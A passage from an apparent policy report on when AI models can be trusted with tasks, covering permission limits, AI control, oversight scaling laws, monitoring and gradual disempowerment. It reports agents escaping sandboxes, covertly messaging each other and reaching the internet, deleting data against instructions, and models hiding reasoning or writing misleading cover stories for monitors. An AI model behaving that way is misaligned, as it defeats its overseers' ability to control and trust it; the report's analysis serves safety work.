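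An instruction to the agent is not a limit of this kind, as Lemkin found with Replit's agent. An agent can also have wider permissions than its task suggests if it can find a powerful access token, as happened at PocketOS. A company therefore has to restrict what each password and token can do, and keep the powerful ones where the agent can't read them. Isolation can also fail. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that in 2026 agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left test environments meant to confine them. Cai and Satter of Reuters attribute some of the incidents to misconfiguration. The company should test its limits by trying forbidden actions with the agent's credentials and checking that they fail.

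Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose writing down an agent's authority in three tiers before anyone builds the agent. The tiers are actions it may take alone, actions it may only propose, and actions it may never take, whatever its instructions. In their example, an agent prepares hospital patients for discharge. It may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists by itself. It may draft the discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them. It may never sign the discharge order or change a standing medication order.

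Arora and colleagues would also forbid certain combinations of tools, which is the right response to the problem with the refund agent. They want the agent to have explicit stopping conditions too, such as a maximum number of attempts, because an agent that keeps trying can do a lot of damage. In the hospital, the agent would stop if information missing from a chart hadn't turned up within two hours. They developed the scheme with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it on real systems.

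The approval tier is only practical if most actions don't need it. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 3 percent need approval, reading the 30 requests takes two and a half hours at five minutes each. If 20 percent need approval, reading them takes almost 17 hours, and people with that many requests tend to approve them without looking closely. The company can reduce the number of requests by widening the list of allowed actions, but it then has to work out the worst case again.

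The company may also get the worst case wrong. Its estimate covers only the sequences of actions its engineers thought of, and a more capable model may find others, even though the true worst case doesn't depend on the model. This is less of a problem for a single cap on spending than for a list of 50 permissions that could interact.

### Why text is hard to bound

An agent that can only write text still affects the world through the people who read it, so H(a) has to include whatever they do as a result. Suppose a hospital lets a model send each patient one message of up to 300 characters after an operation. "You can stop taking your blood thinner today" is within the limit, and a patient who follows this advice could have a stroke. Limits on the length and number of messages restrict how much the model can tell people and how many people it reaches, but not what they do next.

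In the example from Arora and colleagues, the agent is not allowed to send discharge instructions to patients, and a clinician has to approve its drafts. This is sensible, but it replaces a limit on the agent with a human check, so the patient's safety depends on whether the clinician notices the sentence about the blood thinner.

If the model can only choose from, say, 40 letters that clinicians have written, there is a real limit on the harm it can do. The worst it can do is send patients the wrong letters, and clinicians can work out in advance what would happen if a patient received each one. They can leave out any letter that would be dangerous if it went to the wrong patient. But the model then can't answer questions that nobody anticipated, and answering those is often the reason for using a language model.

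Code counts as text when a model writes it and somebody else runs it. An agent with no access to live servers can still write a script that an engineer runs there with full permissions. The company would have to limit what the script can do, just as it would limit the agent.

Restricting a model's outputs can still leave an intolerable worst case. Suppose a model that reads hospital scans can report only "signs of disease" or "no signs". If a hospital scans 200 people a day and two of them have cancer, the model could miss both cancers and cause 198 healthy people to be called back for tests. No hospital would accept this every day, so it still has to measure how often the model is wrong. A bank can limit its loan model to lending 100,000 dollars a day, which protects the bank's money. But the cap doesn't stop the model from refusing everyone who lives in the south of the city.

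A model doing alignment research can have a very large effect even with few permissions. It might only be able to write reports, but if researchers rely on those reports to decide how to train its successor, limiting its access to computers doesn't limit the harm those reports could cause.

### Planning for a hostile model

When no strict bound is available, developers can still plan for a model that works against them. AI control consists of safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the model tries to cause it. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which models adopted one in controlled settings. Because AI control doesn't assume good intentions, developers don't have to establish the model's intentions. They rely instead on assumptions about what the model can do and about its overseers, the people and software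 that watch it. The argument for this approach is that these assumptions are easier to test than intentions. Developers can measure how well overseers perform and, as Hubinger argued, test what a model can do. They can also start now, with models whose internals nobody understands.

The main doubt is whether the assumptions will remain true as models improve. A cap on refunds works however capable the agent is, but overseers who can follow one model's work may be unable to follow its successor's. Evaluators may also underestimate what a model can do, and they might not find out until the safeguards have failed. AI control is therefore most convincing when a model's abilities are well short of those needed to defeat the safeguards. As that margin shrinks, developers again need evidence about the model's intentions.

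## Sorting use cases by the understanding they demand

A proof checker, a weekly re-reading of scans and a cap on refunds can each make it safe to delegate a task to a model nobody understands. Anyone deciding on a use case has to work out which of these safeguards the task allows, and what to do if it allows none. People have proposed ways of sorting tasks for almost fifty years, and they disagree mainly about which feature of a task to sort by.

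### Decisions about goals and values

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) treated how well a computer makes a given kind of decision as an empirical question. He distinguished decisions under clear standards from decisions under fuzzy ones. A bet on a horse either wins or loses, so a bettor who keeps picking winners doesn't need to justify the picks. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" and "incorrect" grades in the same way, so the professor's justifications matter more. Moor thought evidence about a computer's internal operation was useful in practice but not essential in principle, because a good enough record is sufficient reason to trust the computer.

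He made an exception for records that people have some reason to distrust, where justifications matter even when the standards are clear. A model that can recognise tests fits this exception, but nobody can take its written justifications or its chain of thought at face value.

Moor then rejected three plausible rules. The first would keep computers from making any decision people want to make themselves, but a computer that diagnosed illness far better than doctors could save many lives. The second would reserve for people whatever they do better, but some of that work is so dull or dangerous that a small loss of competence would be worth accepting. The third would require that people can always override the computer, but Moor imagined computer-driven cars that rarely crashed except when their passengers took over.

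The one rule he kept was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or which of them come first. People judge all other decisions by these goals, so they would have no standard for judging a computer's choice of goals.

In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Johnson (2025) objects that this rule is impossible to follow, because values are intertwined with computer decision making. For example, if the scan model flags scans more readily, it finds more cancers but also sends more healthy people for biopsies, so its threshold implies how many needless biopsies one early diagnosis is worth. A hospital can choose that threshold itself, but it can't choose every trade-off in a language model's advice, because nobody has a list of them.

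Moor admitted that his rule leaves computers a very wide range of decisions. Of the five running examples, the rule matters most for alignment research, where the model's work could influence its successor's goals.

### What people would hand over

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) studied which tasks people want to delegate to AI. It collected 100 tasks and proposed four factors that might explain people's preferences: motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and trust in the AI. Each participant rated one task and chose one of four levels of delegation: (1) the person works alone, (2) the person leads and the AI assists, (3) the AI leads and the person assists, or (4) the AI works alone. The survey drew 1,000 responses, ten per task. Half concerned doing the task oneself and half asking somebody else to do it.

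Level 2 was the most popular, and no task averaged 3.5 or more. Trust was the best predictor of the chosen level. Belief in the AI's ability had a correlation with that level of 0.52 in one version of the survey and 0.59 in the other. Risk had no significant correlation with it after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants also rated how important it was to understand the AI's reasons, and these ratings did not correlate significantly with the level they chose either. People who wanted reasons were about as willing to delegate as people who didn't, though this doesn't show that understanding is unnecessary.

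Preferences can also have little to do with safety. Participants gave reading a bedtime story to their child an average level of 1.8 and scheduling an important business meeting an average of 3, although they thought a failure at the meeting would do more harm. They wanted to read the story themselves. A company can therefore use a survey like this to learn which delegations people would resent, but not which ones would hurt them. The averages for single tasks are rough, since each rests on about five people who often disagreed. Opinions of what AI can do have also probably changed since 2019.

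### Characteristics of the task

Tomašev and colleagues look at the task itself and list eleven characteristics. Besides reversibility, three of them bear directly on how much understanding a task requires:

- Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be.
- Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to validate the result. Mathematical proofs are at one extreme and allow what Tomašev and colleagues call "trustless" delegation. Open-ended research is near the other, and requires either a highly trusted worker or costly supervision.
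- Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference. A client who wants a compelling logo has to keep telling the designer what she likes, whereas an objective task can have strict pass-or-fail terms.

They also point out that supervising a model on a high-consequence task can cost so much that a person would be cheaper.

The list doesn't include a rule for combining these characteristics, and they often conflict. A proof that a bank's encryption is secure is highly critical but easy to verify. A eulogy is nearly impossible to verify formally, but the family can read it and ask for another. Criticality alone therefore can't determine how much understanding a use case demands, although several institutions start from it.

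### Levels, lists and bans

Safety engineers demand stricter evidence where a failure would do more harm. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for electronic systems in cars, engineers rate each hazard by severity (how badly it could hurt people), exposure (how often the car is in situations where the fault would be dangerous) and controllability (whether the driver could still prevent the accident). The ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest, and hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. A fault that makes a car swerve on the motorway could kill people, could happen on almost any trip and leaves the driver little chance to react, so it gets level D. If most drivers could correct the swerve, it would get level C, so a safeguard can reduce how much evidence engineers need.

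DO-178C, the corresponding standard for aircraft software, has five levels. Software whose failure could cause a crash is at level A and must meet 71 objectives. Level D has 26 objectives, and level E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety, has none. At the higher levels, developers must also trace the source code to the requirements it implements. They can't do this for a neural network's weights, since nobody wrote them to implement anything. Applied strictly, the standard would keep large models out of critical functions, whatever their record.

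The kind of understanding can matter as much as the amount. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, distinguishes two kinds of project. Some need to explain an accident after it happens, which requires grade 1 in the terms used here. In others no accident is permissible, so engineers need to predict the system's behaviour, which requires grade 3.

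The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by area of use. Konrad and colleagues list critical infrastructure, road traffic, employment, credit, education and law enforcement among its high-risk areas. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release but don't have to explain their internal mechanisms. A list of areas is easy to apply, but it matches the danger only roughly. A model that checks whether loan forms are complete falls in a listed area but can do little harm, while alignment research isn't on the list.

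In January 2026, Singapore published guidance for organisations that use AI agents. According to the digital ministry's release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), organisations should begin by choosing suitable use cases and limiting each agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should also define when a person has to approve an action. IMDA updated the framework on 20 May, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new version treats the use of other companies' agents and the system's complexity as factors that affect how likely harm is.

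The update also suggests monitoring how often human reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. This can reveal when human review is only a formality. If an agent is wrong in 5 percent of cases and its reviewer overrides it in 0.1 percent, the reviewer catches at most one error in fifty.

The International Committee of the Red Cross comes closest to making understanding a condition of use. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it proposes a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The treaty would ban those whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people. It would limit the targets, duration and area of use of other autonomous weapons, and require a person to supervise them.

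Under the laws of war, a commander must assess whether an attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon selects the exact target and moment only after she activates it, so she has to assess in advance every strike it might make. The ICRC regards using such a weapon without being able to predict its strikes as "tantamount to blind firing".

A commander has to be able to predict a weapon's effects, and understanding its mechanism is not enough for that because the effects also depend on the surroundings. Landmines, which the ICRC counts as simple autonomous weapons, are an example. Everyone knows how a mine works, but whoever lays it can't know who will step on it. The proposal doesn't cover software that only supports human decisions, so it would not have applied to Maven's recommendation of the school in Minab.

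### Six components and a minimum rule

Verification Coverage, the standard that Konrad and colleagues propose, sorts use cases by the institutions around them. It has six components:

- Domain coverage: what share of the model's real use falls within the authorised task?
- Verifier strength: can somebody check the outputs, and do the checks still work as the model approaches the checker's own ability?
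- Monitoring maturity: does the organisation have a statistically valid plan for detecting failures after release?
- Accountability clarity: is a named party responsible?
- Contestability: can the people affected get reasons and appeal?
- Revocation readiness: has the organisation decided in advance what would make it withdraw the model, and who would do it?

An assessor gives each component a 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and a 0 otherwise. If v₁ to v₆ are the six scores, the result is

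VC = min(v₁, v₂, ..., v₆)

If any required component scores 0, the result is 0 and the organisation must not go ahead. A result of 1 only means that it may consider going ahead.

With a weighted sum, a model could pass despite lacking a component. Suppose a hospital's scan model has every component except monitoring, and all six have equal weight. It would score 5/6, or 0.83. If the hospital required 0.8, it would approve a model whose failures it had no plan to detect. A loan model lacking only an appeals procedure would also score 0.83, although the bank would have to fix a different problem. If monitoring had a weight of only 0.05, the scan model would score 0.95. Under the minimum rule, both models score 0, and the list of components shows what is missing.

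The minimum rule is demanding. Konrad and colleagues rate how well existing institutions in five areas supply each component (high, medium or low), and every area has at least one low rating. The low rating is for monitoring in medicine and credit, and for revocation in employment. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of hiring software, but a bad audit doesn't automatically end the software's use. Autonomous vehicles score low on contestability because a pedestrian has no means of appeal. Criminal justice has four low ratings out of six. These ratings describe the surrounding institutions, so a particular hospital could still pass by setting up its own monitoring.

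Konrad and colleagues anticipate the objection that such scores create false precision, and they propose safeguards against it rather than avoiding measurement. Assessors would always publish all six components, and improving one component could not make up for another that is missing. They would also require the assessors to be independent and their disagreements to be recorded.

This addresses the concern about the total score better than the concern about the individual scores behind it. Someone still has to decide whether a two-page monitoring plan is "sufficiently documented", and under the minimum rule that one judgement can determine the result. Publishing the disagreement helps, but the hospital still receives either a 1 or a 0.

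More seriously, none of the six components limits the worst thing a model can do. A company could name a responsible manager, monitor its server agent closely and be ready to withdraw it within a minute, and still lose everything to one command.

Arora and colleagues include this concern. Their test for whether a task needs an agent has six criteria, most of which should hold, and several conditions that rule an agent out, such as unverifiable outcomes or irreversible actions. One criterion is bounded risk. Another is an advantage over simpler methods, and the team has to define that advantage in advance. Their hospital discharge agent, for example, has to reduce delays by at least 20 percent over 90 patient episodes. They reject an agent for reviewing code because a simpler use of a language model would be enough. The discharge agent passes despite the high stakes because a clinician approves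 its work.

### An ordered procedure

The procedure below, developed for this report, sorts use cases by the minimum understanding of the model that each requires. It assumes that the organisation has described the task, model, setting and safeguards, that a named person is responsible for the results and can stop the model, and that delegating the task is worth the effort.

1. Does anyone owe the affected person the true reason for the decision? If so, the organisation needs grade 1 understanding before it lets the model decide. Otherwise a person has to decide independently of the model.
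2. Can somebody check each result before it takes effect? The check must cover everything that matters, and the model must not be able to do serious harm while it works. If so, grade 0 is enough.
3. Can people notice and undo errors before they add up? No single error may be too serious to undo. If so, grade 0 is enough.
4. Is the worst permitted sequence of actions tolerable, including for people outside the organisation? If so, grade 0 is enough within those limits.
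5. If no safeguard is sufficient, what would somebody have to know about the model? Grade 2 may be enough if the remaining danger comes from one property, such as a hidden objective. If the danger is how the model will behave in situations nobody can list, the task requires grade 3. Until somebody has that understanding, the task stays with people, though the model may advise them.

Reasons come first because protecting against errors doesn't provide reasons. The bank owes Dana a true reason for refusing her, even if the refusal was right.

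Checking, undoing and limiting are alternatives, so one is enough if it covers all the serious harm, but many use cases need a combination. For example, backups can restore data that a server agent deletes, but not the privacy of customers whose data it leaks, so the company also has to prevent the agent from sending data out.

Verification Coverage requires all six components, whereas this procedure can accept a use case based on one safeguard. The two work well together because the six components are a good list for testing claims about that safeguard. For example, a hospital that relies on noticing errors should have to show that it has a monitoring plan and someone ready to act on it.

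### The five tasks

The table assumes that a large language model performs every task, and that the organisation has the safeguards described for it in earlier sections.

| Task | True reason owed? | Results checked first? | Errors undone in time? | Worst case tolerable? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write formal proofs | No | Yes, by the proof checker, once people have read the theorem | Not needed | Not needed | Delegate at grade 0 |
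| Report on hospital scans | No, a reason the doctor can check is enough | No, a radiologist would have to read every scan | Yes, if the hospital re-reads enough scans | No, the model could miss every cancer | Delegate at grade 0 while the re-reading continues |
| Decide on loans | Yes, for refusals | No, repayment takes time | No, losses appear too late | For approvals, yes, with a cap on lending | Approvals at grade 0. Refusals need grade 1 or a person |
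| Run servers with full permissions | No | No, nobody can predict every effect | No, one command can delete data and backups | No | Needs grade 3, so people keep control and the model proposes commands |
| Do alignment research on its successor | No | Partly: proofs and repeated experiments | No, errors may appear only once the successor is in use | No | Delegate the parts others can check. The rest needs at least grade 2 |

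The verdict on scans requires the most judgement. The flaw in the earlier example, which made the model miss an extra tenth of cancers, would send about six more patients a month home undiagnosed. If radiologists re-read a fifth of the scans the model passed, they would find about one of those six, so they might need several months to recognise a pattern. The decision depends on whether that is soon enough or whether the hospital should pay for more re-reading. The procedure doesn't settle this, so the hospital has to, and it should compare the result with how many cancers its radiologists miss.

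Changing one fact can reverse a verdict even if the model stays the same. Suppose the company replaces the server agent's full permissions with the three capped ones from the previous section and blocks the agent from sending data out. The worst the agent could do is now tolerable, so the company can delegate at grade 0.

The scan-reading task can also stop qualifying for delegation. Suppose the hospital dismisses its radiologists because the model performs so well. Nobody re-reads the scans any more, so a flaw is discovered only when patients return with symptoms, perhaps two years later. The hospital can no longer undo errors in time, and the worst case is as bad as before. It would need grade 3 understanding to know which scans the model will misread. Nobody has that understanding, so the task should go back to radiologists, but the hospital no longer employs any.

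### Where strict and lenient readers part

Hubinger's 2023 proposal starts with the model instead of the use case. Following it would mean asking, before the other five questions, whether the model could cause a catastrophe if it tried. If it could, its developer would need at least grade 2 evidence about its objectives before anybody used it, even to write proofs.

Konrad and colleagues treat a model's mechanism as one of four sources of evidence, alongside tests of behaviour, independent review, and input from experts and the people affected. They consider evidence about the mechanism necessary only where no other signal is reliable.

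The two readings lead to the same conclusion about a weak model. A small image classifier reading the scans couldn't cause a catastrophe in any setting, so the strict reader's extra question wouldn't change the conclusion. Both readings probably also rule out relying on a capable model's unchecked alignment research without evidence about its objectives.

Lenient and strict readers disagree about the verdicts in the table that accept a capable model at grade 0. A lenient reader is satisfied with the proof checker and the sealed machine the model works on. A strict reader replies that the seal is also a safeguard, and that whether it holds may depend on whether the model tries to break it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were supposed to be taking a test in a sealed environment.

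The strict reader is right that assessing the worst *permitted* action, as the procedure requires, assumes the model is contained. But nobody can yet reliably rule out a hidden objective, so the strict position would stop nearly all use of the most capable models, including uses in which the model can only return text to a proof checker. The position is more convincing for agents with many tools and permissions, because they have more ways to escape containment and engineers are more likely to have missed one.

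### What people already delegate

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what people use models for without any such procedure. It covers 249,834 conversations from the consumer version of Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with a tool that hides individual conversations, and the Stanford researchers received only grouped results. An AI model sorted the conversations into four tiers by how reversible the task was, who would see the result and how much an error would matter. About a third involved no task with clear stakes, and the shares in the table exclude them.

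| Tier | Typical task | Share of tasks | Users who substantially reworked the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private notes, throwaway code | 20% | 46% |
| Operational | A draft presentation for one's own team | 24% | 49% |
| Consequential | A delicate email to a client, a budget forecast | 44% | 60% |
| High stakes | A regulatory filing, a contract with legal liability | 12% | 52% |

More than half of the tasks were therefore consequential or high-stakes. About 24 percent of legal and financial guidance conversations were in the top tier, the highest share of any category.

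People were more careful when more was at stake. High-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long as ephemeral ones (12.4 turns against 6.5), and the share of users who took the output unchanged fell from 21 to 13 percent. But users reworked high-stakes output less often than consequential output, and more of them mainly asked for explanations (21 percent against 11). Shao and colleagues worry that this could weaken oversight where it matters most. People may instead have been trying to understand, for example, a contract before signing it, and we can't tell which from the grouped data.

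Most of these conversations are advice in the sense used here. The person led and the AI assisted in 72 percent of them, while the AI worked alone or with minimal input in only 18 percent. That level of autonomy was most common for jobs such as making slides (59 percent) and rare for personal medical guidance (5 percent). The closest thing to high-stakes delegation is the 13 percent of top-tier conversations in which the user took the output as it was. These made up about 2,500 conversations in a random sample covering two weeks, though some of those users may have edited the text later.

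The tiers measure what is at stake before anyone applies a safeguard. A contract counts as high-stakes whether or not a lawyer reads it before the client signs, so the study can't show how many of these uses would fail the procedure. The sorting may also be less accurate than the sample of a quarter of a million conversations suggests, because the researchers refined the model's instructions for each category until its labels matched their own on only ten sample conversations.

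The sample also leaves out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products in which the model acts as an agent. Questions about undoing errors and limiting permissions matter most for agentic work, which Shao and colleagues describe as a large and growing share of AI use at work.

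## Whether the sorting lasts as models improve

A company that authorises a use case today will probably run it on a newer model within a year. The newer model will usually make fewer mistakes, so the company may assume that the delegation has become safer. That doesn't follow, because the risk in each task also depends on two other quantities:

risk = chance of a harmful act × chance that the safeguards miss it × harm it does

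The numbers in this example are invented, and one unit of harm is what a harmful act by the old model would do.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful act | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Chance that the safeguards miss it | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Harm | 1 | 100 |
| Risk | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

The new model is ten times more reliable, but the risk is fifty times greater. For the risk to stay the same, the new model would have to act harmfully in at most two of every million tasks, 500 times less often than the old one.

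People are more likely to miss an error if the model's work becomes harder to follow or if they stop looking closely. The harm rises if the model can do more with the permissions it has, or if somebody gives it more permissions. A safeguard therefore still works after an upgrade only if the quantity it controls doesn't depend on the model.

### When the overseer is the weaker party

Many checks rely on somebody who can follow the model's work. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the overseer is less capable than the model it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop the other, the Houdini, from getting away with something:

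- In Mafia, a group of villagers tries to work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others.
- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard judges which answer is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months. The Guard plays its monitor, and another model decides what happens.

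Engels and colleagues rated each model in both roles on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard wins half the time when the two ratings are equal, and 9 percent of the time when the Houdini is 400 points ahead. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

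They used the fitted curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates were 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for Backdoor Code and 9.4 for Wargames. The figure for Debate is hardly better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates also allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80 percent chance each would give a 51 percent chance overall.

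The trends within the games are more encouraging than these percentages. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. In Debate and Wargames it hardly helped the Houdini, so the result depended almost entirely on the Guard's ability. A company that upgrades its monitoring model along with its agent might keep up in tasks like these, but its human reviewers won't improve at the same rate.

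Backdoor Code showed the opposite trend, with ability helping the Houdini more. Stronger models were more likely to produce a working flaw but no better at hiding it, so the trend reflects coding skill more than skill at deception.

These were simple games in which the models played assigned roles, and the hidden flaws were often obvious to people. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well a real monitor would oversee a current agent. The general pattern has some other support. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which weaker models could judge stronger ones under some conditions but failed when the gap between them became too large.

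Engels and colleagues also calculate the cumulative risk when oversight has to succeed for every new generation of models. If each generation has a chance p of escaping control for good, the chance that people are still in control after n generations is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1 and a new generation every six months, this falls below one half after three and a half years (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48), so a risk that seems worth taking once may be unacceptable if it is repeated with every generation.

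### Reasoning that no longer appears in writing

People who monitor agents rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model plans a break-in without writing the plan down, a monitor that reads its reasoning will find no sign of the plan before the model acts.

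Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports claims that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Her sources are anonymous, so this is weaker evidence than the companies' own findings about named models. If it is true, monitoring could fail without any visible sign, because a reviewer would notice missing reasoning but could mistake a plausible false account for a successful check.

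Developers can respond by monitoring the model's internal state. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes classifiers that sample the internal activity behind every token and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. They need roughly 20 percent more computing power, and OpenAI now requires them for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. But a hospital that rents a closed model can't install such a monitor itself. As written reasoning becomes less useful, customers depend more on the developer to monitor the model.

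An alert also has to lead to action quickly enough. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an incident on 20 September in which an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. An agent that acts once a second could take 9,000 actions in that time. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but somebody still has to decide to give the order.

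### The same permissions in more capable hands

When a company replaces the model behind its server agent, the agent may become able to achieve different things even if the list of permitted actions stays the same, because the danger often lies in combinations of actions. With 50 permitted actions, there are 125,000 possible sequences of three steps and nearly 10^17 of ten, too many for engineers to examine. Some may be harmful, and a weak model would be unlikely to find those or carry them out.

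Suppose a harmful plan takes 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the plan in 12 percent of attempts (0.9^20). At 99 percent per step, it completes the plan in 82 percent of attempts. So the improvement that makes a model useful for long tasks also makes long harmful plans practical.

More capable models also keep trying for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that this persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When staff tried out a long-running model, it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The company suspended access and built new tests from what it learned.

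The containment failures at OpenAI began with ordinary services that an engineer might easily have left off a list of an agent's dangerous permissions. In July, the agents wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate, and to connect to the internet. In September, the agent reached the outside chatbot through a misconfigured service for looking up internet addresses.

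A numerical cap, such as the shop's daily limit on refunds, depends less on the model's abilities, but only if the agent can't break into the payment system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A shop that caps such a model's refunds is also relying on the security of the program that enforces the cap. The shop can reduce this dependence by having its bank enforce a second cap on a system the agent isn't connected to.

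### How approvals become routine

A better model can also make its reviewers less careful. Suppose an engineer reviews 100 requests a day from the server agent. If 5 percent of them are mistaken, she finds five mistakes a day and has good reason to keep reading. If a new model makes a mistake in only one request in 2,000, she finds one about every 20 working days. After three weeks without a mistake, she may approve the next request at a glance.

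She experiences only the lower failure rate, but her attention could still be worth more than before. If she would catch every mistake, the average harm she prevents by reading one request is the failure rate times the harm a failure does. The failure rate has fallen by a factor of 100, so reading a request is now more valuable if a failure does more than 100 times as much harm as before.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervise agents, using millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with agents its customers had built. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 percent.

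Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but they do it by watching and intervening when something looks wrong instead of approving each step. This is plausible, although people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who stop earlier, and they may be attempting harder tasks. Watching and intervening is a reasonable way to supervise work that people can correct afterwards, but it would not have stopped the command that deleted PocketOS's data within seconds.

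Human oversight seems to decrease on the tasks where it is hardest to replace. Among customers' agents, a human was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Only 0.8 percent of these agents' actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 in a sample of 998,481, but the share is low enough that a company could have a person review every irreversible action and let the rest through. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones, which a person could review in 40 minutes at five minutes each.

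The rule depends on recognising irreversible actions. Claude sorted the actions in the study and judged each one separately, so the figure leaves out harm that builds up over several reversible steps. It also sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower than those reported.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93 percent of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because 93 percent of the requests may deserve approval. A company can check whether its own reviewers are careful by adding harmless test requests that a careful reader would refuse and counting how many get approved.

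Software can take over part of the review. Anthropic's engineers describe a classifier that blocks risky actions by an agent. In one of their examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Unlike a human reviewer, a classifier doesn't become less accurate from boredom, but the company has to measure how much it misses, as with any other check.

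### How delegation spreads

Unlike a model trained only to read scans, a general-purpose language model can take on a new task as soon as somebody types a new request. Suppose a bank authorises one to summarise loan applications, and a loan officer adds "Would you lend to her?" to his request. The answers seem sensible, so his colleagues copy the question, and a year later most of them follow the model's recommendations. The bank now delegates decisions to refuse loans, although it never authorised this and neither the model nor its permissions have changed. It could detect the change by regularly reading a random sample of requests and counting how many fall outside the authorised task.

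Anthropic's study also found changes that didn't depend on new models. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest 0.1 percent of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users had become more trusting or more ambitious. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled.

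Competition makes it harder for AI companies to limit how AI is used. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) describes a dispute in which the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns. One company's refusal therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a use.

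AI companies are under the same pressure in their own work. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic warned that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive pressure.

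*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that many delegations, each acceptable on its own, could together remove people's influence over the institutions they live under, even if no model seeks power. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of this work, they have less reason to serve those interests. Losses of influence in one area can also spread to others. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence the government that might have protected those workers.

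Suppose a benefits office with 200 caseworkers is ordered to reject valid claims. The order may fail if 50 of them refuse or talk to journalists. If a model does the work and five people supervise it, far fewer people can object. The model might have made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers on every ordinary day, and the office might have had good reasons to authorise each use.

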